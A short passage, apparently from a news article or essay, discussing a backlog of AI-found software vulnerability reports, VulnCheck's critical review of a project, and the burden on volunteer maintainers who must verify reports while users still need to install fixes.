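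The backlog may look worse than it is. Maintainers need time to respond to recent reports, some may have repaired flaws without anyone updating the ledger, and many flaws are probably minor. VulnCheck was also reviewing the project critically. But this should be an easy case, because a software flaw is usually a familiar kind of problem, a maintainer can test the repair, and the repair doesn't require a treaty. AI removed much of the work of finding the flaws but left maintainers, many of them volunteers, with thousands of reports to check. Even after a maintainer publishes a fix, users still have to install it.
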